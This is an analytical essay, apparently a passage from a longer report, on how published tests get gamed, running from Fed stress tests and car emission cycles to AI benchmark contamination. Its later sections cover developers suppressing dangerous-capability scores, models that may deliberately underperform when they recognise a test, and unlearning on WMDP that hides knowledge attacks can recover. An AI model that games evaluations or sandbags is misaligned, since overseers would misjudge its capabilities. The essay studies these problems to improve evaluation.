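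Barr also said that inviting comments in annual reviews could make the models slow to change, as OFHEO's had been. He said banks would object to changes that raised their requirements but not to those that lowered them, so the test would tend to get easier over time. If the Fed later decided that disclosure had been a mistake, the banks would still know the models.

Nobody knows how much banks would game published tests. Barr noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase, but did not quantify the effect on capital. Money and Banking openly assumes that banks game the tests, because the pressure to maximise profits is so strong. The post recommends more secrecy instead, with the Fed choosing the balance sheet date at random so that a bank can't make itself look safe for just one day. That would be a form of run-time sampling, and the Fed could combine it with published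 models.

### What the Federal Reserve decided

In February 2026 the Fed settled the scenarios for that year's test, with unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by about 30%. But the board also voted to keep each bank's existing buffer until 2027, so the results could not change any bank's requirement. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's work on bank supervision, said waiting would let the Fed correct its models in response to public comments.

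Barr voted against the freeze and called it an example of the stagnation he had predicted (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). The delay may be a one-off effect of introducing the new process, but it shows how consultation can separate a test from its consequences, at least for a while. All the large banks passed that summer and paid out a record amount to shareholders, according to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

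The Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, with Barr voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian report on the Fed's announcement. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks each year and count whichever causes the greater loss. A bank that has arranged its trades to survive one shock may still do badly in the other.

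From 2028 the Fed will base the buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. It expects the reforms together to reduce the yearly movement in requirements by about half, and simple arithmetic suggests that averaging could do this by itself. If R is the result in a given year, the averaged requirement changes from one year to the next by

(Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ)/2 − (Rₜ + Rₜ₋₁)/2 = (Rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ₋₁)/2

If results vary independently around a steady level, results two years apart typically differ no more than results one year apart, so averaging each result with the previous year's halves the usual annual change. The Fed could therefore have addressed much of the banks' complaint about volatility while keeping the models secret, but not their complaint that they couldn't check the calculation.

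An evaluator of AI models could reduce noise the same way, but with more risk, because an average that includes last year's model would understate the danger if the new one is much more capable.

Some critics would rather stop using the test to set capital requirements. Orrick's *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing* (2025) reports that Barr had suggested separating the two in September 2025. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that Barr's approach would abandon the Fed's commitments on transparency. With less money depending on the result, banks would have less reason to game the test, but they would also be under less pressure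 to change after a weak result.

Nobody can yet say whether the critics were right, because the first test under the final rules takes place in 2027. Even then, it may take a real recession to reveal which losses the published models underestimated.

### Cars and the laboratory cycle

Better measurements exist for car emissions, because researchers can compare a car's laboratory results with its emissions on the road. Until 2017, new cars in the European Union had to pass the New European Driving Cycle. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory for just under 20 minutes, covering about 11 kilometres. Manufacturers knew every acceleration in advance, so they could tune an engine to run cleanly during the test, regardless of how cleanly it ran on the road.

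Volkswagen installed software that fully switched on the pollution controls only when it recognised the laboratory test. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained the software. The problem extended well beyond Volkswagen. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars from several manufacturers. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

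For carbon dioxide, the same organisation estimated that new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. A laboratory cycle gentler than normal driving could explain a constant gap, but the growth in the gap means that some of the improvement was score inflation. Official emissions fell by about 30% over the period, which, given these gaps, implies a fall of only about 10% on the road.

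In September 2017 the EU began requiring new car models to pass an on-road test as well. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules state the permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, but the traffic, weather and hills vary between trips. The manufacturer knows what the test covers but not the exact conditions, much like an AI developer that has read a description of an evaluation's domain but not its items.

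The EU at first allowed cars driven on the road to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later up to 1.43 times. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted on average about three quarters less nitrogen oxide than those approved under the previous version of the standard.

The on-road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide. To measure carbon dioxide, the EU replaced the old laboratory cycle with a longer and more realistic one, which is also fixed and published. This removed most of the old gap, but the gap then began to grow again while the new cycle stayed the same. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated the gap at about 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for cars from 2022.

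But that growth may have another cause. The EU used official emissions from around 2020 as the baseline for later targets, so manufacturers had a reason to report high figures in the first few years. The fall in nitrogen oxides may also have other causes. The on-road test arrived soon after the Volkswagen scandal, when manufacturers faced prosecutions and large fines and were fitting better exhaust treatment. The EU also varied the test conditions and moved the test onto real roads at the same time, so a fixed, published road route might have achieved part of the improvement.

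### Separating disclosure from everything else

The Fed's reforms will be just as hard to interpret, because the Fed is changing its models as it publishes them. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last. If capital requirements fall after 2027, the cause could be gaming, easier models or safer banks.

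Carmakers' behaviour is the strongest evidence that companies will tune a product to a fixed, published test when doing so saves money. It is less useful for predicting the size of the effect in AI, because a developer can retrain a model much faster than a carmaker can redesign an engine. The on-road test also suggests that a regulator can publish the rules and still get useful results if it varies the conditions, although the test's effects are hard to separate from those of the scandal.

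A regulator could get a clearer answer by using a second test, as researchers did with Texas schools. The Fed, for instance, could keep a second set of models secret, apply both sets to the same balance sheets every year and compare the changes in predicted losses. The secret models would need to be about as accurate as the published ones and, like the low-stakes school test, have no consequences for the banks.

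## How much do published tests inflate AI models' scores?

AI researchers measure score inflation much as Koretz and others did in schools, by giving the same models a second test that nobody has prepared for. Where researchers have tried to match the two tests, models have sometimes scored no higher on the published one and sometimes up to about 16 percentage points higher. Part of that gap may be due to the second test being harder, so researchers put most of their effort into ruling this out.

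### Matching an old test with a new one

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the calculation for a model m:

gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control)

The matched control is a set of unpublished tasks about as hard as the public ones. A model that solves 80% of the public tasks and 70% of the control tasks has a gap of 10 points.

In March 2023 the engineer Horace He posted an informal test of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The presence of the old problems in its training data could explain the gap, but the sample was tiny and the recent problems may have been harder.

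Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) matched their tests much more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of the public set GSM8k. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed.

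The team then checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were no harder.
- Two old models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

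The first version of the study found drops of up to 13% on the new problems, a figure Cruz and Aji cite for the Phi and Mistral families. The revised version puts the largest drop at 8%. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even models with clearly inflated scores had some real skill. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

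Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them before.

A model that solves 95% of fresh problems can gain at most five points by memorising the entire test, and by June 2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8k. The small gaps between GSM8k and GSM1k scores are therefore weak evidence about how much memorisation inflates scores on tests where leading models still get many questions wrong.

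### Newer comparisons with harder tasks

Programming tasks leave more room for inflation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study of 20 models that paired public tasks with unpublished "twins". Some models scored higher on the public tasks, but the largest gap, 16 points, was not typical. The same source cites a 2025 comparison by Prathifkumar and colleagues, in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, as on control tasks. They were six times as good at finding which files to change. Memorization could explain a gap that large, but so could harder control tasks.

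Another method is to change public tasks slightly and compare scores on the two versions. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks. Epoch AI says its makers wrote them from scratch to limit contamination. Lo and Lo (2026) altered the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and adjusted the scoring to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated this comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

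An extra requirement can make a task harder for any model, so inflation may not explain all of these drops. A model trained before DeepSWE came out would be a useful control, like the two old models in the GSM1k study. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a paraphrase alone can also shift scores drastically.

*RealSWE* (2026) tested the effect of format by rewriting benchmark tasks as requests a real user might make. All seven models solved fewer tasks, losing between 10.3% and 16.2% of their original scores. At the average loss of 13.6%, a model that had solved 60% of the tasks would now solve about 52%. Some of the loss is probably due to extra difficulty, since real requests may leave out helpful details. But the original scores still overstate how well the models will do for users.

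### Benchmarks with a public and a private part

Some evaluators publish part of a benchmark and withhold the rest, so they can compare any model's scores on the two parts. The following table gives results for models tested on both.

| Benchmark | Model | Public part | Withheld part | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 |
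| APEX-SWE | SWE-1.6 Preview | 52.7% | 31.7% | 21.0 |
| APEX-SWE | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.3% | 26.8% | 14.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview) | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 |

The largest gaps between public and private scores are the least informative about inflation. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) drew the 731 public tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* from open-source projects and the 276 private ones from software they had bought from start-ups. They attribute the gap in scores between the two sets to the difficulty of working with business software. They also kept back 858 tasks from other open-source projects to check for overfitting later, and comparing scores on those with scores on the public tasks would be much fairer.

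*APEX-SWE* (2026), another programming benchmark, divides both its open and withheld parts equally between the same two kinds of task. Models averaged 40.7% on the open part and 27.9% on the withheld part. But the open part has only 50 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone gives each model's gap a standard error of about eight points. Averaging over many models helps very little because they were all tested on the same 50 tasks, which may happen to be easier than the withheld ones.

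In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, using 400 public puzzles and 100 withheld ones. The gap between its scores on the public and withheld puzzles was only about one and a half standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. A harder private half would lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, so the differences between developers suggest memorisation more strongly than the average gap does. They still don't prove it, since the public half may happen to contain more of the tasks that OpenAI's models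 do well. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate.

The way an evaluator selects tasks can also create a gap. *Benchmarking is Broken* gives the example of two equally good models that each solve half of all tasks. A test built only from tasks that model A solves and model B fails would give A 100% and B 0%. If an evaluator removes the tasks that current models can solve from the private half of a test, those models will do worse on that half even if they have never seen the public half.

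An evaluator could separate difficulty from exposure by randomly splitting the tasks into a public half and a sealed half, and testing some models before publishing any tasks. Suppose an early model scores 50% on the public half and 46% on the sealed half. The public half is then about four points easier. If a later model scores 70% and 58%, exposure probably accounts for about eight points of the 12-point gap.

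### OpenAI's audits

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes, while contamination raises scores.

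To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test, for example, checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

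There is separate evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem to test for memorization. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details for some problems, and Gemini did so after seeing only a problem's identification number.

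This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points they gained. The gain probably depends on the faulty tests. A good programmer can solve a fair problem without having seen it, but a test that requires a function name the problem doesn't mention favours a model that remembers the original fix. If models could pass the 82 faulty problems only through memory or lucky guesses, the highest score without either would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so they could gain little more by solving problems fairly.

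Keeping the benchmark secret wouldn't have solved the problem, because the bugs and their fixes were already on the web.

OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, since its checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, the leading models' scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. (Deng and colleagues' early scores of over 40% probably reflect different test settings.)

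OpenAI doesn't explain how the best model scored 80.3% despite the problems found in the second audit. The automated review found 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, including 4.1% with tests that were too lenient. That leaves about 23% with unfair tests or poor instructions. If no model could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 77%. The best model must have passed some of them, either by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the original code.

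### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for contamination by letting models keep writing after they have answered a question. The researchers tested four base models, which have been trained on large collections of text but not yet trained further to be useful assistants. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval and 80% of those in GSM8k.

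The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5, and Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3.

ERNIE's loss of 16.6 points is a poor estimate of its score inflation, because ERNIE would have solved some of the problems it recited anyway. On GSM8k, the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it could recite and 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it got 99% of the recited questions right and 97% of the others. Either ERNIE has most of the skill that these tests measure, or it has also memorised many items that it didn't recite, and testing it on new items would show which explanation is right.

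The same researchers also repeated a study by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) on Terminal-Bench, in which AI agents complete tasks by typing commands and can't see the scoring rules. They found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what appeared to be hidden scoring rules while working on nine of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi-K3 did so on one. In one task, which asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model listed the exact vocal ranges that the scoring program checked.

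That example isn't conclusive, since music textbooks also give vocal ranges. An automatic judge, which can make mistakes, counted the cases. Schaeffer and Räuker have better evidence. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following that rule.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the test's announced format and subject, without using any test items. Researchers call this training on the test task, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls it "benchmaxxing". It may be an honest attempt to improve the model, but if the training covers only what the test covers, it is domain-level gaming.

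Zhang and colleagues found signs that memorised items don't explain the whole gap between models' GSM8k and GSM1k scores. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the models with the most inflation, was relatively unlikely to reproduce the text, while the Llemma models had seen a few GSM8k problems and showed almost no inflation. The researchers suggest that some developers had collected similar problems for training, or had chosen the version of their model that did best on GSM8k.

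As with school tests, fresh items in the same format can fail to detect much of this kind of training, so the evaluator needs to test the same skill in a different form, as *RealSWE* does with its rewritten requests. If most of the gain disappears, the model has mainly learned the format, but if the gain remains on new formats and neighbouring topics, the model has probably improved at the skill itself.

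Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who introduced the term in 2024, proposed another check, in which every model gets the same practice before the test. Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 55%, but both score 60% after training on the same few thousand practice problems. The newer model's original lead came from preparation. On a dangerous capability evaluation, the 60% may also be the most useful score, because someone trying to misuse either model might be able to give it the same practice.

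### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can inflate its score without training on the items or the format. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Cruz and Aji report as many as 27 private versions.

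In the invented security test, suppose a developer submits 27 versions of a model that each solve half of all programs, and each version is tested on a new secret draw of 60. The standard error of each score is 0.065, and the best of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the average. So even though the items are sealed, the developer can expect to report about 38 out of 60 for a model whose true level is 30.

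The evaluator can correct the error by retesting the highest-scoring version on another draw of items, where it should score about 30 again. The evaluator could also publish every result, or accept only one version of each model.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that when developers run a public test after every change to a model and keep only the changes that raise the score, the whole development process adapts to the test, even if no item enters the training data.

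### When reuse does little harm

Years of this kind of selection may cause less inflation than one would expect. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition models. In a 2019 study that later inspired GSM1k, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but improvements on the old test came with even larger improvements on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old photographs, the improvements on the new ones should have been smaller. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

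ImageNet's history is only partly reassuring for language models, which may have trained on the tests used to evaluate them. Researchers had reused ImageNet's test photographs to compare models but hadn't trained the models on those photographs.

Some estimates for language models are nevertheless small. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing test items that overlapped with the model's training data changed most benchmark scores by less than 2.5 points, and that a few rose slightly. Developers have an interest in finding little contamination in their own models, but an outside audit, Reddy's *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), also gives modest figures. Reddy found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a popular general-knowledge test, and estimated that contamination added three to five points to the scores of six models. Reddy didn't check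 that estimate against fresh matched questions.

Even deliberate training on test items doesn't always produce a perfect score. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models that had benchmark questions added to the last stage of their training. Their scores rose to about the level of the best comparable models, well short of 100%. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which contamination at the start of training seemed to allow complete memorisation. The tiny model in *CoEval* did memorise all its public questions, and on those it beat GPT-4o mini's 84.5%. On fresh questions, GPT-4o mini scored seven points higher.

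## What changes when the developer benefits from a low score?

A company that sells an AI model wants high scores on ordinary tests of mathematics or programming because they attract customers. On a dangerous capability evaluation, a high score can cost the company money. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual rule that if a model succeeds at the test tasks, the developer has to hold back the release or stop training until it has dealt with the risk.

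Developers have less incentive to want a low score for some skills than for others. Companies buy models to find security mistakes in their own programs, and some developers advertise this ability. No developer would advertise help with a biological or chemical weapon, so developers probably want low scores most in biology and chemistry.

### How much ability a low score can hide

The earlier formula for score inflation assumed that a model had learned the answers to the items its developer had seen. Now suppose that the developer trains the model to fail those items instead. If they make up a random share m of the draw, and the model can solve a share t of the whole domain, its expected score is

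t(1 − m)

With t = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the expected score is 0.2. The model still solves 40% of the items the developer hasn't seen, so its ability in the untested part of the domain is intact.

The score drops by tm, which grows with the model's ability, whereas inflation from memorisation shrinks with it. A model that can solve 90% of a domain gains at most ten points by memorising a published pool, but its developer could hide all 90. Published items are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, the ones evaluators most need to catch. In the invented security test, a model with t = 0.8 should solve 48 of the 60 programs, above the threshold of 40. If its developer has made it fail on half the pool (m = 0.5), it will solve about 24.

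A model that guesses on every four-choice question scores about 25% on average. If it guesses on a share m of the questions and has accuracy t on the rest, its expected score is 0.25m + (1 − m)t, which is never below 25% as long as t is at least 25%.

Comparing published items with fresh ones still works, but the model now scores lower on the published ones. A model with t = 0.4 and m = 0.5 would solve about 12 of 60 published programs and 24 of 60 fresh ones, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. The comparison fails if the developer has suppressed a whole topic or question format, because the model will also score low on fresh items of the same kind. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

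### A public test of hazardous knowledge

Much of the evidence on lowering such scores comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of four-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because developers' own tests were private and covered few kinds of misuse, and outside researchers had no common way to measure hazardous knowledge or compare methods of removing it. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop, while the conference version has 3,668.

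The questions test knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

They also used the benchmark to test "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. The developer needs a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of ordinary texts. Training then minimises

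L = L_forget + α·L_retain

In Li and colleagues' first method, CUT, L_forget measures how far the model's internal activity on the dangerous texts is from a target meant to resemble a novice's. L_retain measures how far its activity on ordinary texts has moved from the original, and α sets the balance between the two. The table below shows the results for two models and their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

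| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Li and colleagues' forget set for biology consisted of research papers that the WMDP question writers had used, and they filtered their forget set for security to match the benchmark's topics. They did not train on the questions themselves, so this isn't item-level gaming. But Angulo and colleagues count training on a test's source documents as a kind of contamination, and here such training could lower the score instead of raising it.

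One check used 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models did about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the effect wasn't limited to the published questions. But the private questions came from the same project and had the same format, so they can't show whether the models would still reveal the knowledge in another form.

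### Removed or only hidden?

Li and colleagues tried to recover the lost knowledge by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack on Yi-34B with one question from biology and one from security. The attack succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but on the unlearned model it produced only gibberish in 2,500 steps. Two questions are too few to establish much, and because the benchmark was public, other researchers could try harder to recover the knowledge.

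In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) examined two unlearning methods, including RMU, which is related to CUT and which later studies also credit to Li and colleagues. Rewording a question in simple ways, or showing the model five examples first, could raise the model's accuracy more than tenfold, so its accuracy must have started below 10%. If the questions had four options, guessing would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than forgotten the subject. Training on unrelated data also restored almost all of the original performance.

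When researchers retrain a model on the dangerous subject itself, they may be teaching it the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to avoid this:

1. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. They applied unlearning to all of them.
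3. They retrained the model on 628 of the facts.
4. They tested it on another 157, which the retraining had not included.

After retraining on the other facts, the unlearned models' accuracy on the 157 facts was at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. Retraining couldn't have brought the 157 facts back if unlearning had erased them. The result held for all three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tried, at settings that preserved the model's other abilities. One of their datasets was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

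The 88% includes correct guesses. If the original model gets 60% of four-choice questions right, the unlearned one gets about 53%. Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so the unlearned model has kept 28 of the other 35 points, or about 80% of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's original weights (the numbers it learned in training), U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the amount of information the weights carry about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be the same as if the organisation had been founded in 1949, which no benchmark score can establish directly.

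*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many studies claiming unlearning failed don't prove it, partly because they rely on crude measures such as multiple-choice accuracy. The objection applies equally to studies claiming unlearning succeeded.

A model can score low on a test of dangerous knowledge and still have all of that knowledge in its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a newer method that leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the model's internal activity while it answers. This lowers Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and hardly changes its MMLU score. The redirection might be enough protection if people can use the model only through the developer's own service, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the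 model without it.

### What the answer format conceals

The format of a test also affects whether a model seems to have lost knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) gives the harmless example of a model that no longer answers when asked for Stephen King's year of birth. It may still pick the right year from a multiple-choice list, because its training suppressed the number "1947" but not the answer letter "A".

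*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that made one model comply with 91.4% fewer open-ended hazardous requests but lowered its score on the WMDP security questions only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mostly learned to refuse. A developer that knows a test's format could therefore choose a method that lowers the score in that format. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well they work. They recommend also asking the model to answer in its own words.

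*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found another weakness in the multiple-choice format. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knew no biology could use such clues to score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. If an unlearned model scores 25%, it may have lost the ability to use these clues, which suggests that unlearning disrupted its handling of the questions altogether. However, a weak model might never have used the clues.

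Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended WMDP to check for both hidden knowledge and collateral damage. They used several attacks on each unlearned model and recorded the highest score that any of them achieved. They also wrote 100 safe questions in each subject that are close to the hazardous ones. These are some of their biology results for the model Llama-3-8B:

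| Unlearning method | WMDP score | Highest score under attack | Score on safe, closely related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good on the public questions alone. Under attack, the SimNPO model recovered most of its lost score, while the RMU model recovered very little. But the RMU model also lost almost all its knowledge of safe, closely related biology. RMU did less damage on Zephyr-7B, where the score on the safe questions fell from 98% to 47%.

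These figures are somewhat uncertain. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write the safe questions, and a human expert checked only those on computer security. Some of their tests also showed the model related questions and answers, which may have given it hints. Still, hints alone can't easily explain such large differences between two methods with the same WMDP score.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) also found damage to harmless knowledge. It generated questions to look for gaps, and unlearned models gave extremely poor answers to 75.2% of those close to the removed subject, although the original models could answer them. Because the search targeted failures, ordinary users would probably encounter such failures less often. Researchers still use the public score to measure success. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, counts lower accuracy on WMDP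 as stronger forgetting.

### What a willing developer gains

O'Brien and colleagues show how a willing developer can use a published test. They used material from WMDP to keep hazardous biology out of their models from the beginning. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents from WMDP's forget set, then removed from the training data every document with at least two of those terms. This took out about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

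O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data. The models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but showed much less knowledge of hazardous biology. Further training largely failed to teach them the subject, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text. The researchers report that several hundred steps or fewer had consistently been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

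O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. A low score on these questions is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score on the original WMDP set. But the key terms used to filter the training data, the test questions and the retraining texts all came from WMDP, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards that WMDP leaves out. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone included it in the prompt. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination held up when the models were both retrained and given hazardous documents.

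Publishing a test can also give developers earlier warning, because they can run it on unfinished versions of a model, whereas an outside evaluator with a sealed test may see only the finished one. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions in this way, training their models only until they reached 50% accuracy. They quote Google, which warned in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that revisions in the next few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm.

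Such warnings depend on easier skills appearing before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can guarantee this, because the two might appear at once or too close together for the developer to react.

A published test also lets outsiders judge whether the developer's preset threshold is sensible. For example, a threshold of 45% on the WMDP biology questions would make little sense, because a program that always picks the longest answer would exceed it. O'Brien and colleagues discovered this because they could read the questions.

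Test descriptions can show developers where to add safeguards. Li and colleagues organised their security questions around four stages of an attack: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. A developer whose model does well mainly on the second stage could concentrate its monitoring there. A single score from a sealed test would not reveal which stage that was.

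Common tests also let laboratories compare results. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* used the same model as Li and colleagues so it could reuse their results for older methods. Developers could compare their models in the same way if they agreed on the test conditions. Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical about what evaluations can prove, think shared results are useful reference points in debates about regulation.

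### When the questions are dangerous

Even if every developer is honest, an evaluator may have to seal test items that could teach an attacker something, regardless of how publishing them would affect scores.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by writing proxy questions, which cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge. A proxy might concern a neighbouring topic, one component of a larger attack, or research that comes before a dangerous step. In computer security, they chose components with mainly offensive uses, so that removing the knowledge would do less harm to defenders.

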